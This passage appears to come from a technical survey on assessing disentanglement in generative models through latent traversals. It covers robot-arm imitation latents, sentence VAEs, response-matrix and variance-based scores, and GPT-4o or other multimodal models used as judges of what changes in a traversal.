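Newer software lets people inspect many traversals at once. *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs* (Jeong, Liu and Berger, 2022) gives the example of a direction that is supposed to make a face younger. It changes only the age in one starting image, but it also changes the smile in another and removes a pair of glasses in a third. The paper's tool follows the same direction from many starting images, scores attributes such as smiling with automatic classifiers, and groups traversals that change in similar ways. Users can then see whether a side effect is common or limited to certain faces. Jeong and colleagues support the tool with worked examples, not a controlled test of whether readers reach better conclusions.

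The user studies of two other tools rely on opinions. In *GANravel* (2023), participants adjusted the directions of a GAN and rated how well they had disentangled them. For *LatentVerse* (2026), which produces reports with plots and scores, people explored their own data and then answered a survey about whether the tool had helped them interpret and compare representations. Such opinions show whether people like a tool, but not whether their conclusions are right. In the guessing task, for example, people gave an entangled autoencoder and the true factors almost the same rating. When people use their own data, there is also usually no known answer to check their conclusions against.

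## Robot cameras and sentences: traversals without labelled factors

Supervised scores need labels, which camera recordings and ordinary text rarely have. Without labels, researchers often use traversals instead, as Duan and colleagues did to check UDR on 3D Cars. Two recent examples involve a robot arm that learns from camera images and language models that encode each sentence as a list of latents.

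### A robot arm and a red cube

In *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, Batra and Sukhatme (2025) trained a robot arm to pick up a red cube. A person steered the arm through 200 demonstrations, and a model learned to encode the camera images and imitate the movements. They wanted the robot to still work when the lighting or the surroundings change.

1. An encoder turns each image into 20 latents.
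2. The model moves each latent to the nearest of 20 permitted values.
3. From these values and measurements of the arm's position, a control network called the policy chooses the next movements. A decoder also reconstructs the image from the same values.

The second step should undo disturbances such as unfamiliar lighting, which may push some latents to values that never occurred in training. The model returns these latents to familiar values. This works best when the latents are disentangled, because the lighting then does not change the latent for the cube's position.

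Batra and Sukhatme said they published traversals because no score can measure disentanglement without the true factors. For each row, they picked a random image from the demonstrations and a random latent, varied the latent from −1 to 1, and decoded the results. They concluded that each latent seemed to correspond to a single factor. In one row, for example, the cube moved along one axis.

Several rows contained jumps. In one, the cube was either on the table or in the gripper, with no positions in between. Batra and Sukhatme suggested two causes: the latents take only discrete values, and imitation training may favour the moments that matter most for the task, before and after the grasp. Discrete values alone are a weak explanation, since 20 of them could represent 20 heights of the cube.

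The jump may also be correct. The other 19 latents stay fixed during the traversal, so the arm presumably stays in place too. For any given arm position, the cube in the demonstrations is either on the table or in the gripper, never between them. The latent would then represent whether the robot is holding the cube, which has only two values.

### What these rows can support

The row with the moving cube shows that, for this model and starting image, changing one latent moves the cube in the decoded image with no other obvious change.

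But each row starts from a different image, so the figure does not show whether a latent has the same effect in other scenes. It also cannot show that a latent encodes only the cube's position, because the encoder might change the same latent when the arm moves or a shadow falls on the table.

The rows also don't show that another training run would produce the same latents. Batra and Sukhatme wrote in an earlier paper, *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* (2024), that one model trained with their method might use a single latent for the sky and the background, while another might use two.

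The robot did record some labels during the demonstrations: its seven joint angles, the width, position and orientation of its gripper, and whether it was holding the cube. A latent that represents holding the cube should predict the last of these almost perfectly, so checking whether it does would test the explanation of the jump. The cube's original position could also be estimated from where the gripper closed on it. Scores based on these records would need care, because the arm's measurements are correlated within a demonstration.

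In simulation, researchers can compare the latents with the true factors. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) does this for six factors, using rendered images of a robot arm in which only the joint angles vary. *ROPES* (2025) also checks its latents against the true values, in partly synthetic images. Neither approach provides labels for images from a real camera, where the light, the background and the objects vary without anyone recording them.

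The 2024 paper did use recorded measurements, but compared them with the latents only by eye. It plotted several latents of a simulated walking robot over time, beside the orientations of the robot's body parts, and noted that both oscillated similarly. Most parts of a walking body oscillate, so the similarity does not show which part a latent follows or whether it follows only one.

### Does success at the task confirm the traversals?

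Batra and Sukhatme also tested the real robot under conditions absent from its training. They compared their method with two existing imitation methods, Diffusion Policy and Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT). The table gives the percentage of successes in 20 attempts.

| Condition | Batra and Sukhatme | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Overhead lights on | 85 | 0 | 15 |
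| Flashlight from the left | 70 | 0 | 55 |
| Flashlight from the middle or right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey cube | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Distracting objects | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The lead over ACT with the flashlight on the left is only about one standard error, but the other leads are larger. These results show that the latents often remain useful when the scene changes, and they do not depend on anyone's interpretation of a picture.

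These results are still only indirect evidence of disentanglement. The two rival methods lack both the disentangled latents and the step that returns latents to familiar values, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The step probably matters a great deal, because in the 2024 paper a model designed for disentanglement but without the step did well in altered scenes at first and then slowly got worse. The policy also never uses the decoder's pictures, so a robot could succeed even if its traversals looked poor.

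This happened in one of the 2024 experiments, where a simulated robot balanced a pole on a cart. The traversals jumped more than those for other tasks, possibly because most training images showed the pole upright in roughly the same place, but performance in recoloured scenes did not seem to suffer. In another experiment, the two kinds of evidence agreed. When the model encoded three video frames together instead of separately, many latents moved two or more parts of the walking robot, and performance in altered scenes was worse. But this version also lacked one of the original's layers, so entanglement may not have been the only cause.

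In the 2025 study, changing the table's colour in simulation made the robot fail almost completely. Batra and Sukhatme suspected that the model had not separated the table's colour from the object's, because the two had not varied independently in training. Varying the table's colour during training reduced the problem. The task results revealed a failure that traversals would probably have missed, since a decoder trained on only one table colour is unlikely to draw another.

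Decoding images of altered scenes is a more direct visual check. The project page for *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* has one video of the camera's view and another of the images decoded from the corrected latents. Such videos show how the encoder handles new inputs, but not what any single latent does.

### What changes when the output is a sentence

A sentence cannot change smoothly. As a latent increases, the decoded sentence may stay the same for several steps before one word replaces another. Many researchers therefore resample a latent instead of increasing it in steps. They keep the other latents fixed, draw a new random value for that one, decode the result and compare it with the starting sentence.

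Sentences in a traversal are compared by meaning, so the reader needs a rule for what counts as one change. *Disentangling Generative Factors in Natural Language with Discrete Variational Autoencoders* (2021), which describes traversals as a novelty for text, used known factors such as tense and the number of the subject. It counted a traversal as disentangled only if one factor varied across the sentences and all the others stayed the same. By this rule, β-VAE mixed tense with number.

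For sentences without labelled factors, researchers often compare semantic roles, the functions of phrases in a sentence. In "animals require food", "require" is the predicate, and "animals" and "food" are its arguments. In *Disentangling semantics in language through VAEs and a certain architectural choice*, Felhi, Le Roux and Seddah (2020) used language-analysis software to find which parts of a sentence each latent affected. They identified latents for verbs, subjects and objects, and could swap one of these elements between two sentences.

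Grammar may require a second change, so such a change is not always a fault. If "a dog" becomes "dogs", "barks" has to become "bark". Meaning imposes limits too. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) found that moving a phrase into a sentence where it did not fit caused unexpected changes elsewhere.

Fluent output is weak evidence of a well-organised latent space. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) explains that VAE training forces the decoder to produce plausible sentences from every reasonably probable point, whatever the individual latents mean. Output that stays the same during a traversal is also ambiguous, because text decoders usually predict each word from the words before it, and *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) notes that they can ignore the latents altogether.

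This makes it hard to compare models by reading. In *Graph-Induced Syntactic-Semantic Spaces in Transformer-Based Variational AutoEncoders* (2023), a new model's traversals stayed on the starting sentence's topic of sea and water, while an older model's drifted to deserts and forests. The paper took this as a sign that the new model had a more regular latent space, but a decoder that responded only weakly to its latents would also stay on topic.

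### Automobiles, airplanes and cold environments

In *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, Zhang (2026) trained sentence models on short scientific explanations. One model, Optimus, is a VAE made from two pretrained language models. Zhang resampled its latents one at a time, starting from "an automobile is a kind of vehicle", and listed six of the resulting sentences. Two kept "automobile" but replaced "vehicle" with "object" or "moving object". Two kept "vehicle" but replaced "automobile" with "airplane" or "car". The other two changed both, for example to "an airplane is a kind of object".

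Zhang concluded that the latent space separates combinations of role and content, such as "automobile" as an argument. In the listed sentences, small moves from the starting point often preserve part of the meaning. But the list does not show which latent was changed to produce each sentence, so a reader cannot tell whether any latent controls only the subject. Similar sentences would also appear if every latent mixed several roles, as long as nearby codes had similar meanings.

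Zhang did identify the latents for another model, T5VQVAE. In the sentence "an animal requires warmth in cold environments", latent 1 changed "animal" to "organism" or "object", latent 2 changed "requires" to "needs" or "wants", and latent 6 changed "environments" to "climates" or "systems".

The latent numbers match the order of the words, counting from zero. T5VQVAE gives each word or word fragment its own code, so each "latent" is a whole code for one position in the sentence. Much of the apparently clean disentanglement therefore comes from the model's design. The separation was also incomplete, since traversing latent 4 changed two words, turning "in cold environments" into "during cold temperatures".

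The same model behaved differently when it had to draw a conclusion from two statements. The correct conclusion was "a child is a kind of object". Changing the code for "object" in the first statement produced "a boy is a kind of young object" and "a young object is a kind of child". So a latent that seems to control one word in one task may affect the whole sentence in another.

Other designs divide sentences among latents differently. According to *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention*, one baseline mostly used a single latent for the subject and verb and another for both kinds of object. When the paper's own model had more latents, it split each role among more of them. Traversals from one model are therefore poor evidence that language has natural latents that other models would also learn.

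### Clusters and roles spread over many latents

Zhang argues that each role depends on several latents together, so scores based on finding one important latent are unreliable for text. The same argument applies to traversals that change one latent at a time. Zhang instead treats each combination of role and content as a region of latent space. *Quasi-symbolic Semantic Geometry over Transformer-based Variational AutoEncoder* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) uses the same framework.

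Zhang looked for these regions with t-SNE, a method that maps points so that those close together in latent space tend to stay close together. Sentences with different subjects or predicates did not separate well on the first map, which Zhang attributed to the small number of examples. Zhang then resampled latents to create more examples, kept only those with the same role and content as the original, and drew a second map, on which the groups were clearly separated.

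The second map depends on the traversals, so it is weak support for the reading of them. Resampling one of 32 standard normal latents typically moves a code less than a fifth of the distance between two random codes, so each original gains close neighbours that t-SNE will tend to draw as a clump. The filter also removes the neighbours whose content changed, which are the ones that would show mixing. The share of sentences removed would be better evidence. Zhang acknowledges that the regions still overlap significantly.

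Zhang also trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of thresholds to individual latents, to tell two kinds of sentence apart. Following the tree's thresholds gives a path from one kind to the other. The path from "fire causes chemical change" to "fire means chemical change" changed eight latents and passed through "smoke can cause harm to organisms". In a test on 100 sentences with "cause", 71 per cent ended up with "mean". This is stronger evidence than a single example, but the path changes many latents, and the rest of the sentence may also change.

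The classifier's accuracy was 0.87 for these two predicates and 0.95 for "water" and "something" as arguments. For conditional and simple sentences it was only 0.58, and guessing between two balanced groups would give about 0.5. Yet the published path for this pair begins with sentences of the form "if something … then …" and ends with simple statements, so a reader who saw only that example would probably overestimate how well the model separates the two forms.

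Software can label roles in text automatically, which makes supervised scores possible, though any labelling errors affect the scores. In *LangVAE and LangSpace*, Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a toolkit that offers both traversals and such scores. They tested 24 sentence models with 128 latents each. At ten samples per latent, a person would have to read 1,280 sentences per model for each starting sentence.

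Across the 24 models, the β-VAE metric ranged only from 0.43 to 0.62, while reconstruction quality, measured by BLEU as shared words and phrases, ranged from 0.11 to 0.84. The model with the highest BLEU had the lowest β-VAE metric, 0.43, and the model with the lowest BLEU had 0.50. A traversal of the lowest-BLEU model would be almost unreadable, because its decoder cannot reproduce even the starting sentence.

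## Measuring traversals by program

A program can generate thousands of traversals quickly, but it needs a way to detect what changed in them. Researchers have used the model's own encoder, the variance of each output value, and separately trained models that recognise or describe images.

All these methods run the decoder, so unlike MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP, they can reveal when an encoder and a decoder use the same latent differently. This mismatch can cause traversals and scores to disagree.

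### Decoding an image and encoding it again

Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, used the encoder in place of a viewer.

1. Draw a random code from the standard normal distribution, decode it, encode the resulting image and record the means.
2. Go back to the original code and replace one latent with a new random value.
3. Decode and encode again, and record the new means.
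4. Compare the two records. Repeat for every latent and for many random codes.

They call the re-encoded code the latent response. Comparing responses instead of the original codes removes noise. During training, the decoder has to produce the same image from every noisy draw around that image's mean, so it learns to ignore small shifts in the code. Re-encoding its output then gives a code close to the mean.

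If h_k(z) is the response of latent k to the code z, the response matrix has the entries

M_jk = √(½ × average of [h_k(z with latent j replaced) − h_k(z)]²).

Two independent draws from a standard normal distribution have an average squared difference of 2, so the factor of ½ makes a diagonal entry M_jj equal to 1 if the encoder recovers every change exactly. The entry is 0 for an inactive latent.

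An entry off the diagonal means changing latent j also moved latent k. This can happen when two latents encode an angle as a cosine and a sine, so that the codes of real images lie on a circle. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and the program changes the code (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 0.6), which lies inside the circle. If the decoder draws the image for the nearest point on the circle, the encoder returns (0, 1). The second latent moved from 0.6 to 1, although the program changed only the first. Changing the second latent moves the first in the same way. Leeb and colleagues suggest treating such a pair as a single variable.

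The response matrix needs no labels and covers the whole latent space, whereas a person usually looks at a few starting images. It can also register side effects too faint for a viewer to notice. However, it misses changes that the encoder does not respond to, even if a person could see them.

The matrix also fails to detect mixing when the encoder and decoder mix the factors in the same way. If the grid of positions is rotated by 30 degrees, for example, changing the first latent moves the circle diagonally, and the encoder maps this movement back to the first latent. The matrix then has ones on its main diagonal and zeros elsewhere, as it would for a perfectly disentangled model.

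### The causal disentanglement score

To detect this kind of mixing, Leeb and colleagues use labels. They take a group of images that are identical except for one factor, such as the same object at every size, and encode them. The program then changes a latent only among the values it takes within such a group, and records the response in that latent. A latent unrelated to size has nearly the same value for the whole group, so it should produce no response. (The printed formula draws the starting code from the whole standard normal distribution. Even an unrelated latent would then respond, so the starting values presumably come from the same group.)

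The result is a table with an entry M\*_cj for each factor c and latent j. The causal disentanglement score is

Σ_j (largest M\*_cj for latent j) / Σ_j Σ_c M\*_cj,

rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0. A latent can affect one factor without penalty, but any response to a second factor lowers the score. For two factors rotated by 30 degrees, each latent has entries in the ratio 0.87 to 0.5, so the fraction is 0.63 and the rescaled score is 0.27.

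Like DCI disentanglement, the score does not penalise a missing factor. It also allows several latents to share a factor. In one model trained on 3D Shapes, two latents together encoded floor colour, and the codes formed ten clusters in the plane of those latents, one for each colour. A traversal of either latent alone would cross only some of the clusters, and the value of the other latent would determine which ones.

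Leeb and colleagues compared the score with DCI disentanglement and MIG for eight β-VAEs trained on 3D Shapes.

| Latents | β | Causal disentanglement | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 24 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
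| 24 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

The causal score and DCI disentanglement rank the models in the same order except for one pair of neighbours, but DCI disentanglement is lower for every model. Leeb and colleagues suggest that DCI counts correlations between a latent and a factor even when the decoder does not use that latent to draw that factor.

The two formulas would also give different results for the same table. Suppose 80 per cent of a latent's total belongs to one of six factors and 4 per cent to each of the others. The causal formula gives 0.76 and the DCI formula gives 0.54. The consistent gap is therefore weak evidence of a difference between encoder and decoder. The paper also warns that such correlations may unfairly penalise larger codes, but the gap averages 0.11 with 12 latents and 0.04 with 24.

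### A latent that follows size without controlling it

A β-VAE with β = 4 and 24 latents gives better evidence. The table of importances behind its DCI score linked both latent 4 and latent 20 to the object's size. In the response matrix, changing latent 20 moved latent 4, but not vice versa. The table of responses to single factors showed that latent 20 mainly controlled size. Leeb and colleagues concluded that latent 4 was only correlated with size.

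DCI disentanglement therefore penalises latent 4 for a mixture that its traversal would hardly show. Both results can be correct. In the encoder, size influences latent 4, which matters to anyone who wants to measure a property from that latent. In the decoder, latent 4 has little effect on size, so anyone editing images with it can ignore the correlation.

Latents 20 and 4 are both inputs to the decoder, and changing one does not change the other, although Leeb and colleagues describe latent 20 as a cause of latent 4. The response in latent 4 appears only when the encoder processes the new image. Either the decoder changes the object's shape slightly as the object grows, or the encoder wrongly encodes the larger object as having a different shape. The response matrix does not show which is happening, but a person could tell by looking at the traversal of latent 20.

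Encoding a generated image can also introduce errors, because the image may be unlike any of the encoder's training images. According to Leeb and colleagues, a large difference between a code and its response can reveal regions of latent space where the encoder does not recognise the decoder's images. A traversal through such a region may look reasonable to a person even though the encoder would map its images elsewhere in latent space.

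### Measuring the variance of the output

Lang and colleagues measure the decoder's output directly, without encoding it again.

1. Encode an input and choose one latent. Fix each of the others at a random draw from the encoder's distribution.
2. Move the chosen latent through 500 or 1,000 equally spaced values and decode each one.
3. For every output value, such as a pixel or a column in a table of data, compute the variance along the traversal.
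4. Average these variances over many inputs, and repeat for every latent.

The result is a table with one row per latent and one column per output value, which the researcher can display as a heatmap. This makes traversals usable for data that have no natural visual form. In a model of white wines, for example, one latent was associated with fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, and another with density, alcohol, residual sugar and total sulphur dioxide.

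For small changes, each entry is approximately

(slope of the decoder)² × (variance of the steps),

where the slope is the change in the output value per unit of the latent. The formula is exact for a linear decoder. Suppose the first output value is 3 times the first latent plus 0.5 times the second, and the second output value is 2 times the second latent. Seven steps from −3 to 3 have a variance of 4.67, which gives these entries:

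| | First output value | Second output value |
|---|---|---|
| First latent | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| Second latent | 1.2 | 18.7 |

The second latent's side effect on the first output value is a quarter as large as its main effect, so after squaring, its entry is only a sixteenth as large as the main effect's. On a heatmap, that cell would look almost blank. The program has measured the side effect, but a person who looks only at the colours could miss it, just as they could in an ordinary traversal.

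Like MIG, variance does not depend on order, so a folded latent gets the same entries as one that moves the object steadily, even though a viewer would see the object jump in the folded latent's traversal.

For images, the table shows where a latent has an effect but not what the effect is. A bright area around the hair could mean a change in colour, length or style. For photographs of celebrities, Lang and colleagues therefore print ordinary traversals next to the heatmaps and use both to name latents such as hair, skin tone and head angle. The program makes the check less dependent on a few starting images and small samples of steps, but a person still has to interpret the result.

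### Ranges centred on the data

The program also needs a range for each traversal. Lang and colleagues found that ranges centred on each input's own code identified informative latents better than one fixed range for all inputs, but they give no figures for this comparison. They used a fixed range of −2 to 2 for handwritten digits, one unit either side of the mean for celebrity photographs, and five units either side of the mean for real tabular data.

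For synthetic tables, they set the range to 15 times the encoder's standard deviation on either side of the mean. This can exaggerate the effect of inactive latents. In the public replication of β-VAE, an active latent has a variance of 0.0004 and an inactive one has a variance of 0.92, so the active latent would move 0.3 units either way and the inactive one 14.4. The steps of the inactive latent would have 2,300 times the variance, so even a very weak effect on the output could produce a large entry. Giving every latent a range of the same width, centred on its mean, avoids this problem.

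### Aligning latents from different runs

Lang and colleagues train each model ten times, or five times for the celebrity photographs, and average the tables. The order of the latents differs between random seeds, so they align the rows before averaging.

1. In each run, divide the latents into two clusters by their KL divergence, and treat the cluster with the higher average as informative.
2. Use the run with the most informative latents as the reference.
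3. Correlate the row of each informative latent in another run with each informative row in the reference run.
4. Pair the two rows with the highest correlation, set them aside and continue until the best remaining correlation falls below a threshold, usually 0.5.
5. Assign the remaining latents at random.

The variance is the same whether an object moves left or right, so reversed latents match without any correction. The procedure also compares how latents change the output, as a person does when looking at two sets of traversals, while UDR compares the encoders' values.

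Choosing the best match first can produce a poor overall result. Suppose latent A in the reference run correlates at 0.90 with latent 1 in the other run and at 0.85 with latent 2, while latent B correlates at 0.80 with latent 1 and at 0.10 with latent 2. The procedure pairs A with 1 and leaves B without a match. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 would have given every latent a good match. Lang and colleagues mention methods that optimise all the pairs together, but leave the comparison to future work.

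The average can also hide differences between runs. If only five of ten runs learn a particular latent, the random assignment in the last step averages its row with unrelated rows from the other five. The result may look like an entangled latent even if no run contained one. Reporting how many runs had a match for each latent would help readers recognize such cases.

### An index that needs no labels

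Lang and colleagues summarise the averaged table in one number, the Latent Space Separation Index. For each pair of latents, they add up the absolute differences between the two rows and divide by the sum of all the entries in both rows. The result is 1 if the latents affect entirely different output values and 0 if their rows are identical. To get the index, they combine the results for all pairs, then multiply by the share of output values that the strongest entries cover and by a measure of how evenly the latents divide the total effect.

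In the two-latent example, the separation is 0.96 but the index is only 0.71. Removing the side effect would raise the index only to 0.74, so most of the deduction comes from the first latent's stronger effect on the output, not from mixing.

To test the index, they trained six types of VAE on synthetic tabular data with known factors, including their own bfVAE, which combines FactorVAE's penalty on dependence between latents with a target for the KL divergence. The table shows the results for data with 15 columns and four factors.

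| Model | Index | β-VAE metric | FactorVAE metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| FactorVAE | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| β-VAE | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Lang and colleagues describe the relation between the index and the supervised scores as consistently monotonic, meaning that the scores rise with the index. In this table, that holds only for the top two models. DIP-VAE-I has the third-highest index but the lowest score on the β-VAE metric, and the β-VAE has the lowest index but the third-highest score on the FactorVAE metric. The index's rank correlation is 0.66 with the β-VAE metric and 0.64 with the FactorVAE metric. With six models, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance.

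On a larger dataset with 100 columns and six factors, the β-VAE came last on all three measures. But four of the other five models scored 1.00 on both supervised scores, so the data cannot show whether the index ranks good models correctly.

FactorVAE's result on the smaller dataset resembles those of the models that scored well despite missing a factor. By the paper's count, FactorVAE had at most three informative latents for four factors, yet it had the second-highest index and a β-VAE metric of 0.99. Its FactorVAE metric of 0.90 does not fit this count, because three active latents would limit that score to 0.75. The clustering may have classified a weak fourth latent as uninformative, or the metric calculation may have included inactive latents.

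The index is much lower for images. Even bfVAE has an index of only 0.18 for handwritten digits and 0.12 for celebrity photographs. A low value does not prove that the latents are entangled. A perfectly disentangled model of a moving circle would also have a low index, because horizontal and vertical position change many of the same pixels. The index is a good guide to disentanglement only if each factor changes output values that the other factors do not.

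Lang and colleagues also computed the index from the encoder, using a regression that relates each latent to the input values. For the β-VAE on the smaller synthetic dataset, this gave 0.91, compared with 0.37 from the traversals. Some of the difference is due to the regression, which sets aside associations shared by several latents and removes weak ones. Even so, a researcher who had only the encoder's result would have judged the model very differently.

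### Letting another model judge what changed

A pretrained model can identify what changes in a traversal, using terms that people use. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for sequences such as videos, in which some factors stay constant and others change over time. For example, a cartoon character may keep the same hair colour throughout a clip but change position from frame to frame.

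Their main test swaps latents between videos instead of moving one latent in steps.

1. Assign a group of latents to each factor.
2. Keep the group for one factor, say hair colour, and replace all the other latents with those from another video.
3. Decode the result and let a pretrained model, the judge, identify the value of every factor.
4. Check that the hair colour is still the same, and that the other factors match the original video only as often as chance would predict.
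5. Repeat for every factor and many videos.

The judge can be a classifier trained on labelled data or a general vision-language model, which accepts images and text. Barami and colleagues had GPT-4o choose each answer from a fixed list.

Their software can also use swaps for the first step. It exchanges a few latents between two videos, decodes the results and uses the judge to identify which factor changed, much as a person would with a traversal. But for the published results they used a faster method that predicts the labels from the latents and so depends only on the encoder. If the encoder and decoder use a latent differently, this method can assign the wrong latents to a factor, and the swap test will then fail even if the decoder has a clean latent for that factor.

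Automatic assignment still did slightly better than matching by hand. For SKD, an earlier model, it raised the swap score on cartoon characters from 0.69 to 0.70. In a similar test with newly sampled latents, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.71.

The swap score has a high baseline. On a video version of dSprites, an ordinary VAE scored 0.60 although its DCI disentanglement was 0.00. Barami and colleagues acknowledge that their way of averaging raises the scores and compresses the differences between models. The swap score can also conflict with an encoder-based score. On videos of 3D Shapes, SKD had a higher swap score than the β-VAE (0.80 compared with 0.72) but a much lower DCI disentanglement (0.23 compared with 0.54). A mismatch between encoder and decoder could contribute to this conflict, as could the scores' different definitions.

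### How reliable is the judge?

Barami and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels for 100 real videos of people talking. The table gives the share of labels that agreed.

| Factor | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Sex | 1.00 |
| Glasses | 0.99 |
| Facial hair | 0.95 |
| Background colour | 0.92 |
| Skin colour | 0.89 |
| Hair colour | 0.84 |
| Earrings | 0.82 |
| Hair style | 0.81 |
| Lighting | 0.72 |
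| Age group | 0.65 |
| Shirt colour | 0.63 |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the factors have between 2 and 16 possible values. For earrings, the only possible answers were yes and no, so if few people in the videos wore them, answering "no" every time could be as accurate as GPT-4o. For hair colour, a judge with an accuracy of 0.84 would make even a perfect model seem to lose the colour in about one swap in six.

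They also ranked the six models in the benchmark with GPT-4o's labels and again with the true labels, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly on cartoon characters and 3D Shapes. The ranking used the average of four scores, three of which are DCI scores and do not involve decoded images, so the agreement mostly shows that GPT-4o can label clean, synthetic videos. On the real videos, the best model produced blurry faces, and swapping the person's sex also changed the background. The accuracy figures in the table come from the original videos, so they may be too optimistic for images like these.

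A judge can apply the same question to thousands of outputs without knowing which method produced them, which removes much of the selection and personal preference from the comparison. Barami and colleagues warn that examples chosen by eye may mislead, and recommend them only as a supplement to scores. But a judge with a fixed list misses any side effect that is not on the list. If nose shape is not listed, a latent for hair colour that also changes the nose will get the same swap score as one that does not.

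### Multimodal models that name traversals

Asking an open-ended question removes the need for a fixed list. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (*Explaining latent representations of generative models with large multimodal models*, 2024) showed traversals to GPT-4-vision and asked what changed. They trained three types of VAE, each with six latents, on each of three datasets (handwritten digits, dSprites and 3D Shapes), which gave 54 traversals. To decide whether a traversal had a clear meaning, they asked about it several times and measured how similar the answers were. If the average similarity was below a threshold, the program returned "No clear explanation".

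This similarity predicted well whether a person saw a clear pattern. The area under the curve was 0.97, which is the probability that a clear traversal has more similar answers than an unclear one. However, the published figures imply that only five of the 54 traversals were unclear. The program rejected all five and accepted 46 of the 49 clear ones, an accuracy of 94 per cent, but calling every traversal clear would have been right 91 per cent of the time. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same traversals.

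Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-4-vision too often described changes as colour changes and was insensitive to size, position and orientation. In one traversal of 3D Shapes, it mistook a change in the wall's orientation for a change in background colour. When a latent mixed several factors, the model typically named only one. Human viewers also overlook side effects, but the omission is particularly harmful here because a short, confident label makes an entangled latent look disentangled. Answers varied more for entangled latents, however, so the similarity score can provide some warning.

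Zhu and colleagues measured how closely the texts matched human descriptions in wording and meaning, so it is hard to tell how often the names were right. For β-TCVAE on dSprites, GPT-4-vision scored 0.193 on ROUGE-L, which measures the words two texts share in the same order. InstructBLIP, another multimodal model, scored 0.194, although it often just repeated the question.

*LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) added a second row of images in which the same latent varied but other properties differed. The prompt stated that both rows showed the same pattern of change and asked for a description of it. With GPT-4o and β-TCVAE, ROUGE-L rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on 3D Shapes, from 0.16 to 0.37 on dSprites and from 0.37 to 0.56 on celebrity faces. Without the statement that the rows shared a pattern, the score on 3D Shapes was only 0.32. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gained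 only about 0.03 on 3D Shapes.

The second row addresses the reliance on one starting image, but the model is told in the prompt that the latent has the same effect on different images, which a viewer would want to check. The model will therefore look for what the rows have in common and may ignore the differences. The three human annotators received the same prompts, so their descriptions could share this bias. The shared prompts may also have led people and models to use similar phrases, which would increase the overlap between their descriptions without making them more accurate.

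Even with the second row, GPT-4o could not reliably identify positions, orientations or fine facial features. These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Researchers could measure the improvement with traversals from a generator whose latents are the true factors. They could mix two factors in some of the traversals and count how often a model names both.
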